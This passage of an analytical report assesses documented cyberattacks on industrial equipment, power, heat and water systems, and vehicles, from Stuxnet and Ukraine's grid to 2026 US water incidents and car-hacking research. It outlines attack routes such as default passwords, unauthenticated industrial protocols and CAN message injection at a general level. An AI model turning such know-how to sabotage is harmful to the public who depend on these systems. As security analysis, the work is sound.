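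The effect on the nuclear programme is harder to establish. Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that the sabotage had delayed it by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found little support for this in the inspectors' data. Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, and she argues that the discovery of Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could correct. The officials' calculations, unlike her figures, aren't public. Rising output doesn't rule out a delay, though, because Iran might have produced still more with the lost centrifuges. A delay of some months is plausible, but the estimate of two years looks biased by the officials' wish for the operation to have worked.

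### Two steel plants

The evidence on the German steel mill is a short passage in the 2014 annual report of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. Attackers used deceptive emails to get into a steel company's office network and moved from there into the production network. Control components began to fail, until the plant could no longer shut down a blast furnace normally, which caused massive damage. The BSI judged that the attackers understood both computers and the production process.

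The BSI didn't name the plant, the date or a suspect, or say how long the intruders had prepared. Robert M. Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, who analysed its account for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out that the attackers may have caused the damage unintentionally, by disrupting the controls while trying to do something else. The BSI is a serious source with no obvious reason to invent the incident, so it probably happened. But outsiders can't check any of the details, and retellings in which hackers blew up a furnace go beyond what the agency wrote.

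The evidence on the Iranian plant includes a video but no independent investigation. On 27 June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow announced that it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. Its video, apparently from a security camera at Khuzestan Steel, shows workers leaving an area before a machine spills molten steel and a fire starts. The group said it had taken care to protect people. Khuzestan Steel's chief executive said the company had foiled the attack and its production lines were undamaged.

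The video is hard to reconcile with that denial, but it doesn't show what made the machine fail. Researchers at Check Point, an Israeli security company, linked a program from the attack to malware that had hit Iran's railways in 2021. That program locked users out and displayed a message, but this doesn't explain the spill. Israeli journalists hinted that Israel was behind the group, which Israel hasn't confirmed. It is unknown how long the intruders prepared. A cyberattack probably did cause the fire, but the main uncertainty is how it did so.

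Two older stories are too poorly supported to count. Thomas Reed, a former US official, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that software sabotaged by the CIA had blown up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, but no public document confirms it. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that hackers had caused a pipeline explosion in Turkey in 2008, but the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* later disputed important parts of the story.

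### Why there are so few cases

In the cases with enough public detail to judge, the attackers knew the particular system before they attacked it. Boden had helped to install his target, the boy in Łódź had studied the trams, and Stuxnet's makers had centrifuges to practise on. This supports the view of some specialists that process knowledge is the difficult part of such an attack. However, the sample is tiny and probably skewed, since insiders are easier to identify than strangers.

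The two people who worked alone also benefited from equipment that accepted signals without checking who had sent them. They didn't need to break into a network, but they had to be nearby. An AI on a distant server couldn't have repeated either attack unless somebody had put a transmitter within range.

More recent attacks have reached physical equipment without injuring anyone. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for several hours, with no reported damage. In December 2025, attackers disabled controllers at Polish wind and solar farms but did not destroy the turbines or panels.

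### How certain is the count of deaths?

There are no documented deaths from cyberattacks on industrial equipment. The closest call may have been in 2017, when intruders put malware called Triton into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

The count of zero deaths is fairly reliable for large accidents, because an explosion that kills several people brings in investigators. It is less reliable for a single death at a plant that keeps poor records. At Maroochy, the engineers took weeks to realise that a person was causing the faults, and did so only after they started a log. Governments and companies may also keep attacks secret, as the German steel mill's anonymity suggests. The count also excludes any deaths from blackouts caused by cyberattacks, because such deaths are very hard to trace to their cause.

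The total also depends on what counts as an attack on equipment. In September 2024, exploding pagers and radios killed dozens of people in Lebanon, but Israel had hidden explosives inside them. Hacking an ordinary pager could not have had that effect.

Hospital cases are the hardest to classify. In 2020 German prosecutors examined the death of a woman whose ambulance had gone to a more distant hospital because ransomware had disrupted the one in Düsseldorf. They couldn't establish that the delay had killed her. In June 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had died during a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for the hospital. The attack had caused a long wait for a blood result, which was one of several factors that contributed to the death.

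## How have attackers cut off power, heat and water?

Attackers have cut off electricity and heating in Ukraine several times, and have briefly stopped water pumps in the United States. Service usually returned within hours, and the longest well-documented interruption lasted almost two days. In many other cases, attackers stopped equipment but the public noticed little or nothing.

| Attack | Who lost service | For how long | How it came back |
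|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | 1 to 6 hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Areas using about a fifth of the city's night-time power | A little over an hour | Staff reconnected the substation by hand |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings, without heat | Almost 2 days | The utility got its control system working again |
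| Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | Nobody | Valve open for 4 hours | Staff closed the valve |
| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody, though a heat plant's turbine stopped | Short outage | Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs |
| Braham, Minnesota, July 2026 | Nobody reported; about 1,700 residents asked to save water | A couple of hours | Workers ran the pump by hand |
| British generator, July 2026 | Nobody reported | 4 days | Not published |

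### Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine watched a cursor move across the screen by itself and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect a substation to its lines. Intruders also opened breakers at two other companies that afternoon. Robert M. Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway concluded that the intruders had probably spent six months or more preparing. They had got in through emails carrying malware, then stolen employees' passwords and learned to use the companies' control software. They didn't need special malware to open the breakers because they could use the controls on the operators' screens.

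The intruders also tried to delay the repairs. They locked operators out of their workstations, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. They ruined the devices that carried commands from the control centres to the substations. But crews could still close the breakers by hand, so the companies sent them out by road and restored power within one to six hours. More than two months later, Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that the control centres still weren't fully working and that staff were operating some breakers by hand. She added that many American utilities had no manual backup, so the same attack might have cut power for longer there.

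A year later, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer opened the breakers at a large transmission substation outside Kyiv. This time the malware itself sent the commands, using the protocols that grid equipment uses, so nobody had to click through an operator's screen. Staff reconnected the substation by hand in a little over an hour. Ukraine said that in April 2022 it stopped a newer version, which officials thought could have cut off power to about two million people.

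The attack of October 2022 is the least well documented. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a year later that intruders had used a substation's own control software to open its breakers on the same day as a wave of Russian missile strikes. Mandiant didn't say where the substation was, how many customers lost power or for how long. The effect of the cyberattack would be hard to separate from that of the missiles, which were also hitting the grid. Mandiant, like Western governments, blames Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, for all of these attacks on the grid.

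### Heat in Lviv and Poland

In January 2024, with temperatures below freezing, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv lost heating and hot water for almost two days. According to Dragos, the industrial security company that Lee runs, attackers sent commands that made the heating utility's controllers report false measurements, which caused the system to pump cold water to the buildings. The malware, which Dragos named FrostyGoop, used a common industrial protocol that doesn't check who is sending a command. The attackers had probably been in the utility's network since the previous April. Dragos didn't attribute the attack to a particular group.

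An apartment building holds some heat after the supply stops, so a heating failure is less sudden than a blackout. But within two days, rooms can become dangerously cold and pipes can freeze. A city also can't import hot water from a neighbouring region the way a grid operator can import electricity.

The attackers who struck Poland on 29 December 2025 also chose a period of snow and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers.

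At the farms, the attackers broke in through firewalls that required only a password, then used default passwords to disable equipment in the substations. They ruined controllers that exchange data and commands with the grid operator. Operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but it calculated that losing all 30 sites at once wouldn't have destabilised the Polish grid.

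The attack on the large heat plant failed at a late stage. Suspicious activity in its network had begun by spring, including searches for computers with "scada" in their names. In December the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys files. The plant's security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The attackers tried a slightly different version the same day, but that failed too. The wiper used at the manufacturer was a different one, probably written largely by an AI language model. AI had no other reported part in the attacks on utilities described here, though it did have one in the intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

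The attackers came closer to cutting off heat at a smaller plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska disclosed this attack only in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had got into a private mobile network from one of the wind farms. The grid operator used this network to reach remote equipment, and any device on it could connect to any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, and says such networks are often set up the same way elsewhere.

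After a week of exploring, the attackers stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system shut down. The operators began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. The operators reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

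The plant's staff didn't realise it had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. The reset had erased the controllers' logs, and the attackers had damaged the device they came in through, so the investigation took more than three months. If CERT Polska hadn't already known about the other attacks, this one would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error.

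CERT Polska links the attackers' servers to a group called Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as connected to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos instead blamed Sandworm, with moderate confidence. Both groups belong to Russian agencies, though not the same one.

### Who turned off the lights in Caracas?

Parts of Caracas lost power early on 3 January 2026, as US forces seized Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". Many reporters took this to mean a cyberattack, and an article in Fortune (2026) stated as fact that the blackout was caused by manipulating control systems rather than by bombing a tower or cutting a line.

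US officials have said much less on the record. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that Cyber Command and Space Command helped by "layering different effects". A Cyber Command spokesperson told Axios that it was "proud to support" the operation. Neither said that hackers had switched off the power.

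The more specific claim comes from unnamed officials who spoke to *The New York Times*. *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) summarises their account that a cyber operation cut power to most residents for only a few minutes, although some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying had none for three days. SecurityWeek notes that Lee told reporters a cyberattack could have done this, but that establishes only that it was technically possible.

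There is better evidence of ordinary physical damage. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm from military action, quotes a statement from Venezuela's state power company that the attack had severely damaged two substations, which it identified by name and voltage. The company isn't neutral, but Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs that show significant damage to at least three substations.

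The outage, the involvement of Cyber Command and the damage to substations are all well supported, but it remains unconfirmed that a cyberattack turned off any of the lights. The officials' account fits the two durations, because a utility can reclose an undamaged breaker in minutes, whereas a wrecked substation takes days to repair. But strikes on substations could have produced the same pattern without any hacking, since a grid operator can often reroute power around the damage for most customers. Nobody has published malware, logs or other technical evidence that would decide between these explanations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, likewise finds a "fundamental ambiguity about what cyber delivered".

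### Water

The best-known reported attack on a water system may not have been an attack. In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that an intruder had taken over a computer at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, a city of about 15,000, and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that reduces acidity, more than a hundredfold. An operator saw the cursor moving and immediately changed the setting back. The sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that sensors would have detected the change first.

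Two years later Al Braithwaite, who was Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by accident. The FBI then said it hadn't been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. There may still have been an intruder, but Oldsmar is now poor evidence that hackers have tried to poison a town. Many lists of attacks on infrastructure still include it, usually without the later statements.

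In April 2025 intruders fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and left it open for four hours. This released about 500 extra litres of water a second, or some seven million litres in total, enough to fill about three Olympic swimming pools. Nothing flooded, because the riverbed could carry roughly 40 times the extra flow. The owner suspected a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach through the internet. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers, who had posted a video of the control panel.

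American water utilities have had similar weaknesses. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US government ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, broke into controllers made by an Israeli company. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, it put an anti-Israel message on a screen, and staff switched a pumping station to manual control. Two months later a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed for about half an hour before the town took manual control. A Russian-speaking hacktivist group posted a video of the controls. These incidents were small, and the attackers seem to have wanted publicity at least as much as they wanted to disrupt the water supply.

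The 2026 campaign against US controllers was more capable. In April, the FBI and other US agencies warned in the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting controllers at water, energy and local government sites since at least March, shortly after the war with Iran began. The attackers looked for controllers connected directly to the internet, then changed them using the manufacturers' programming software. They also falsified the data on operators' screens. The 2023 campaign compromised at least 75 devices. The FBI gives no total for the 2026 campaign, but says it disrupted operations and caused financial losses in a few cases.

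An update to the advisory on 22 July added more manufacturers to the list of targets. More worryingly, it reported that attackers at one site had loaded a control program that kept the equipment's normal functions but overrode the instructions for keeping it within safe limits. Changes of this kind had also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without any warning. Making such changes requires at least some understanding of the program, and probably of the process it controls. The advisory describes no resulting accident.

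Four days after the update, water plants began to fail in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found one morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Crews took the plant offline, and the city drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water. Workers had the pump running under manual control within a couple of hours. Another Minnesota town, Maple Plain, briefly declared an emergency. Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pumping station failed.

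The number of affected places is uncertain. The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states, while CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* bases its higher figure on unnamed sources. Jenna McLaughlin of NPR reported, citing Minnesota officials, that more than 30 systems were targeted in that state alone. Targeted systems didn't necessarily stop supplying water, and Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026) reported on 1 August that officials considered the water safe. Lee told NPR he couldn't recall another time when so many targets had suffered operational effects at once.

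Iran is the obvious suspect, given the advisory and the war, but the government hadn't officially blamed it by mid-August. One anonymous expert told NPR that intelligence linked the attacks to the Revolutionary Guards. On 20 August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the links to Iran as suspected.

Iran was also suspected of an attack that took a British power plant offline for four days in July (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* (Woollacott, 2026) says it was thought to be the first attack of its kind in the country. Business Today's *Landmark hit* quotes a government source who called the plant's output "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity, and a spokesman who said there had been no risk to the wider energy system. Four days is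 a long outage for the plant's owner, but other generators could easily supply the missing power.

### Why the damage rarely lasted

In most of these attacks the equipment still worked. The attackers had opened a breaker, stopped a pump or locked a controller, and a person on site could undo that without waiting for spare parts. Braham also had water in its tank, which gave the workers time. Manual operation is therefore one of the main defences, if staff can still do it.

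The damage was also local. An attacker can repeat a simple disruption in many places without causing one large disaster. The 30 Polish farms were separate sites, and the attackers had to disable them individually, even though they had automated part of the work. The American campaign reached many towns because each had left controllers open to the internet, but stopping a pump in Braham had no effect on the pumps in Georgia.

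Attackers also misjudged the equipment. The clearest example is the Kyiv attack of 2016, which cut power for an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only the first step in a plan to cause physical damage. The malware also contained a tool to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when something goes wrong. If staff had then hurried to restore power by hand, they might have reconnected the substation without that protection, and a fault could have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. Slowik inferred this plan from the code, so it isn't certain. The tool did fail, though, because its makers had written the relays' network addresses in the wrong order.

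The attackers in the Polish case made similar but smaller mistakes. At the second heat plant they failed to reach some of the motor drives, probably because they hadn't explored the network thoroughly. At the farms, the attack on a network segment stopped at the first device where it failed.

Some intruders may not have tried to do harm yet. US agencies say that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon has broken into American utilities to prepare for a possible conflict, and Dragos found that it had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. In November 2026, the FBI's deputy director told Congress that Iran, Russia and North Korea also seek access they could use in a crisis, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. At the same hearing, the homeland security secretary described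 past Iranian attacks as localised, with minimal damage, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Those attacks are only weak evidence of what an attacker would do in a war, when it would have no reason left to hold back.

### A much larger blackout with no attacker

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, roughly a hundred times as many as the 2015 blackout in western Ukraine, if each Ukrainian customer was a household of two or three people. It also lasted longer. Operators imported power from France and Morocco and restarted hydroelectric plants that can run without outside electricity. Portugal's transmission grid was working again around midnight, and Spain's at about four in the morning. Spanish authorities linked several deaths to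 the outage, including those of three family members apparently poisoned by generator fumes.

The investigators found a technical failure. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and generators disconnected to protect themselves. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, so more generators disconnected, and the grid collapsed within seconds. The Spanish government's inquiry looked for signs of a cyberattack and found none.

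A cascade like this could in principle make the damage from a small attack much larger, since the first plants to disconnect supplied only a small part of the power that Spain eventually lost. But an attacker would have to find the grid in a fragile state, or put it in one, and know which plants to disconnect first, when even the engineers who run the grid didn't see this collapse coming.

People suspected hackers within hours of the Iberian blackout, and the next day a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. People suspected hackers again in November 2026, when technical failures disrupted US banks and air travel during the conflict with Iran. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that maintenance and technical changes had caused the failures.

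## Can a car or truck be taken over from a distance?

Researchers have taken control of moving cars and at least one moving truck by radio, but there is no documented case of an attacker causing a crash this way. The brakes and steering have been the hardest parts to reach. Most of the recent break-ins went through carmakers' websites, where researchers could unlock doors, start engines and track cars on a map but couldn't drive them.

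### Two ways in

The computers in a car or truck usually communicate over shared wiring called a Controller Area Network (CAN). In the classic version, messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a brake computer can't easily tell whether a message came from the collision-warning camera or from a car radio that an intruder controls.

One way to reach that wiring is through the vehicle's own wireless connections. Bluetooth normally works within about ten metres, while a mobile data link can reach a car anywhere with coverage. The other way is through the servers of the maker or fleet owner, which already send commands that the vehicle accepts as genuine, such as "unlock the doors". An intruder who takes over a server can use those functions on every car it serves, but usually can't do more without also replacing the car's software.

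Server-side flaws make up a growing share of the software flaws reported in the car industry. Srijita Basu and colleagues at two universities in Gothenburg examined 413 flaws that the industry reported between 2022 and 2024. The share in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade, according to *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026), an article in the Polish technology magazine CHIP. Part of that rise may reflect where researchers look, since testing a website is cheaper than buying a car.

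The entertainment unit is a common target because it has several of the car's radios and runs software much like a phone's. To control the brakes, an intruder who has taken over the unit must still get messages onto the network the brakes use, and the brake computer has to accept them. Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation* describes how the security company PCA recently broke into a Volkswagen ID.4 by Bluetooth. The team operated the wipers and sunroof and recorded people talking in the car, but the article doesn't mention any control of the brakes or steering. The attackers had to be close by, and somebody had to accept the Bluetooth pairing. Volkswagen denied any risk to safety and took 18 months to start sending out a fix.

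### From a wired laptop to a Jeep on the highway

| Published | Vehicle | Way in | What the researchers controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Unnamed sedan | Laptop wired into the car | Engine, individual brakes, dashboard |
| 2011 | Unnamed sedan | Bluetooth, mobile network, music CD, mechanics' tools | Locks, engine start, microphone, location; in principle the brakes too |
| 2015 | Jeep Cherokee | Mobile network | Transmission; brakes and steering at low speed |
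| 2024 | Kenworth T270 truck | Wi-Fi of a logging device | Speed, which they reduced |
| 2025 | Subarus in three countries | Staff website | Locks, engine start and stop, location |
| 2025 | Cars of one unnamed maker | Contractor's web application | Engine and transmission, by the testers' account |
| 2026 | Cars of two unnamed makers | Login servers | Locks, engine start and stop, horn, lights, location |
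| 2026 | Volkswagen ID.4 | Bluetooth | Heating, wipers, sunroof, microphone, location |

In the 2010 study, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a laptop to a car's internal network and could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that anyone who could get that close could cut the brake lines instead.

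The same group, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, responded a year later with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, which describes breaking into a car's computers without touching the car, including over the mobile network. They also made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart respond simultaneously to a single command, which, for safety, only sounded a chime. In another test, they unlocked a car remotely, started the engine and released the gearshift, so that an accomplice could drive it forward and back.

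Checkoway and colleagues discussed the possibility of disabling the brakes on many cars at once, but called it highly speculative and thought theft and eavesdropping were more practical uses of such attacks. They knew of no attacks outside the laboratory. They didn't name the carmaker, but *Wired* identified it in 2015 as General Motors and reported that the company had taken almost five years to protect its cars fully.

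Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers, took over a Jeep Cherokee with a *Wired* reporter at the wheel. They cut the transmission while he was on a highway, and later disabled the brakes, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*. The Jeep ended up in a ditch.

Valasek and Miller's technical account, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), is less alarming than the video of that drive. They had compared the designs of many vehicles and picked the Jeep as one of the three most promising targets, so it wasn't a typical car. Taking over its entertainment unit let them control the radio and air conditioning, but they couldn't send messages to the brakes or engine until they had rewritten the software on a second chip.

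Even then, most of the Jeep's computers ignored diagnostic commands, which mechanics use, when the car was travelling faster than about 5 to 10 miles an hour. The researchers needed these commands to disable the brakes. They also needed them for full control of the steering, because they had to silence the computer sending the real messages so that the parking-assist system wouldn't receive conflicting ones and shut off. When they sent false messages telling the car to brake, the brake computer detected the conflict and turned off collision prevention. False messages worked more easily on a Toyota Prius they had tested earlier, because its brake computer acted on whichever message arrived more often.

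This protection was incomplete. Valasek and Miller wrote that they had made little effort to get around it, and in 2016, with a laptop wired into the car, they turned a Jeep's steering wheel at higher speed. Together, the two results suggest that a capable attacker might have been able to steer that model remotely at speed, though nobody has shown the whole attack.

### The recall

Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. In its filing to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), it didn't accept that the flaw was a safety defect. It said an attacker would need extensive technical knowledge, a long time to write the code and physical access to a vehicle of that kind. This fairly describes the preparation but is misleading about the attack itself, which needed no physical access to the victim's car.

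The fastest repair was made on the mobile network and required no change to the cars. On 22 July 2015, according to NHTSA, the mobile carrier closed the connection that the researchers had used (Valasek and Miller give the date as 24 July). After that, an attacker had to be within about 30 metres of a car, and only cars whose owners subscribed to a mobile hotspot, roughly 3 per cent of owners, were still vulnerable.

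Updating the cars took much longer, since owners had to install the new software from a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) lists 537,305 repaired vehicles, or 38 per cent, in the first report, from October 2015. After two years, in July 2017, the total was 1,397,612, or nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). That is a very good result for a recall.

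### What a carmaker's website can do

In November 2024 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website that Subaru's staff used to manage connected cars. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* reports that the site covered nearly every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. With a friend's permission, they used her number plate to find her car and then unlocked it, and she received no warning. The site also held a year of location history for each car, accurate to within five metres. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and Curry says nobody had exploited it maliciously.

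In early 2026 the same two researchers got into the login servers of two carmakers, which they agreed not to name. The servers accepted a default password, according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* lists affected vehicles in the United States, Canada and Australia. Both companies fixed the problem about two hours after hearing of it. *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, notes that owners didn't have to update anything because the flaw was on the servers.

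An intruder with this access could find a particular person's car, which is frightening for anyone with a stalker. But the servers could only pass on commands that the owner's app offered. The break-in gave no control of steering, brakes or acceleration during a drive, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*.

The security company Kaspersky claims to have gone further in an audit described in *Grand theft telematics* (2025). It describes starting from a contractor's public web application and finding passwords that led to a carmaker's telematics servers. From there, its team could load altered software onto a car's telematics unit and, through that, reach the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says attackers could have switched off the engine or forced a gear change while the car was moving, and that all of the maker's connected cars were exposed.

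If that is right, an attacker can go through the server to reach the same internal network that Miller and Valasek reached by radio. The steps are believable, but Kaspersky sells security services, and it doesn't name the maker or say whether it tried the commands on a moving car. It also doesn't claim control of the brakes or steering.

### Heavy trucks

Each carmaker uses its own unpublished messages to control a car's parts, and a hacker has to work them out. Heavy trucks are easier in this respect because most use a published standard, SAE J1939, which lets one company's engine work with another's transmission. In 2016 Yelizaveta Burakova and colleagues at the University of Michigan wired a laptop into a 2006 truck and a 2001 school bus. On the truck they could override the accelerator and, at lower speeds, disable the engine brake, which uses the engine's resistance to slow the truck.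 Similar messages worked on the bus.

US law requires most long-distance trucks to have an electronic logging device (ELD), which could give attackers a wireless way in. The device records driving hours so that drivers take their breaks. It plugs into the truck's internal network, and many models have Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily, of Colorado State University, showed that they could wirelessly take control of commonly used ELDs, which came with insecure factory settings, and send any message to the truck. About 880 ELDs were registered in the United States, but only a few dozen were distinct models, according to Vumetric's *Truck-to-truck worm could infect* (2024), so one flaw could affect many brands.

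The team tried the attack on a moving 2014 Kenworth T270. They took over the logging device from a nearby car in 14 seconds and made the truck slow down, but they didn't report steering it. This is the closest public test to the tanker scene, but the T270 is a medium-sized truck, and the researchers had chosen the device and studied it beforehand.

They also built a worm, a program that would use one truck's logging device to find and infect others within Wi-Fi range. They demonstrated it on bench equipment, not in traffic, so how fast it would spread between real trucks is unknown. Jepson's master's thesis, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Electronic Logging Devices* (2024), adds a simulated truck on which other researchers can safely test such attacks.

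### What the driver can still do

In most trucks, the steering wheel turns the front wheels through a mechanical linkage with hydraulic assistance. On a typical American truck, the brake pedal opens a valve that sends compressed air to the brakes without needing a computer. The driver also has a parking brake and, with a manual gearbox, a clutch that disconnects the engine. If an intruder makes the engine race, the driver can therefore still apply the brakes.

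There are exceptions. The anti-lock system can release brake pressure at a wheel to stop it from skidding, so an intruder who took over that system might be able to weaken the brakes. Many European trucks send brake commands electronically and keep compressed air as a backup. Some newer trucks have electric motors that can turn the steering, and a few vehicles, such as Tesla's Cybertruck, have no mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

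Losing air pressure stops a truck, which is the opposite of what happens in most films. Springs push the parking brakes on, and air pressure holds the springs back. A warning comes on when the pressure falls to about 60 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly half the normal level. If the pressure keeps falling, the springs apply the brakes, usually between 20 and 45 psi. The brake pedal works less well as the pressure drops, and a sudden stop can cause a skid or a rear-end collision. But a leak is much more likely to leave a truck stuck in a traffic lane than to turn it into a runaway.

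### Trucks and taxis without drivers

A driverless vehicle is easier to take over than the Jeep in two ways. Nobody is there to take the wheel, and the steering and brakes have to accept electronic commands at any speed because a computer does the driving. An intruder still has to get from the communications link to the driving computer, which designers try to keep separate, and then stop that computer from avoiding obstacles.

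Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, and robotaxis also run in several Chinese cities. Driverless trucks are much rarer. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks put observers back in the cabs at the truck manufacturer's request. In early 2026 it was aiming for more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, compared with roughly three million tractor-trailers on American roads. Another company, Kodiak, runs driverless trucks in the oil fields of West Texas, largely on private roads.

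These companies have described hauling mostly general goods, plus the sand that oil companies pump into wells. No driverless fuel tanker seems to be operating on US public roads, although a company could run a trial without announcing it. A long-standing federal rule requires a driver to attend a truck carrying hazardous material on a public road. The rules that California's motor vehicle department proposed in 2025 for heavy driverless trucks excluded hazardous material and bulk liquids in tankers. For now, a realistic story about a hijacked tanker needs either a driver or special legal permission to operate without one.

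How much remote staff can do depends on the company. At Waymo they mostly advise. If a car's software can't work out how to pass a blocked lane, it requests help, a person suggests what to do, and the car follows the suggestion only if the software rates it as safe. Waymo has described one exception, in which staff can move a stopped car forward very slowly to get it out of the way. Aurora says its staff can't steer its trucks. Tesla told a US senator in 2026 that its staff may drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort, at low speed, and Kodiak has added remote driving for slow manoeuvres. In Las Vegas, staff at the car-rental company Vay sit in an office and drive empty cars through the streets to customers.

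An intruder would gain much more from Vay's kind of link than from Waymo's, because a remote driver's commands have to reach the wheels and pedals without long delays or review. With an advisory link like Waymo's, an intruder could more easily cause a traffic jam than take control of a car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and requested confirmation before crossing. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the cars blocked streets.

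### Defences, and the cars they don't reach

In 2016 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent braked a moving Tesla from 12 miles away. Tesla sent out a fix within about ten days and began requiring a digital signature on software for the car's internal computers. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the car can reject software the maker hasn't approved. A signature requirement would have made it much harder for Miller and Valasek to rewrite the Jeep's second chip. Signing doesn't help if an intruder gets into the system that signs the updates.

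Another common defence is a gateway, a computer between the entertainment network and the driving network that passes on only certain messages. The Jeep's entertainment unit connected to both networks, which is part of why the researchers chose it. But a gateway runs software that can also be hacked, and Tencent's team hacked Tesla's.

Two United Nations regulations have made this kind of work compulsory in Europe, Japan and some other countries. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to show that they look for and manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life, and Regulation 156 covers how they deliver software updates. In the European Union, Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars since July 2024. To meet it, many carmakers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard that describes how to assess risks but doesn't prescribe particular devices. Porsche stopped selling the petrol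 Macan in the EU in 2024 instead of redesigning its electronics to comply.

The United States has no equivalent approval system, but it restricts who may supply the technology. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars makers from selling new passenger vehicles with certain connection or self-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar ban on hardware starts with the 2030 model year. The rule doesn't cover heavy trucks. It addresses only the risk that a foreign government orders a supplier to misuse its access, and wouldn't have prevented any of the American break-ins above.

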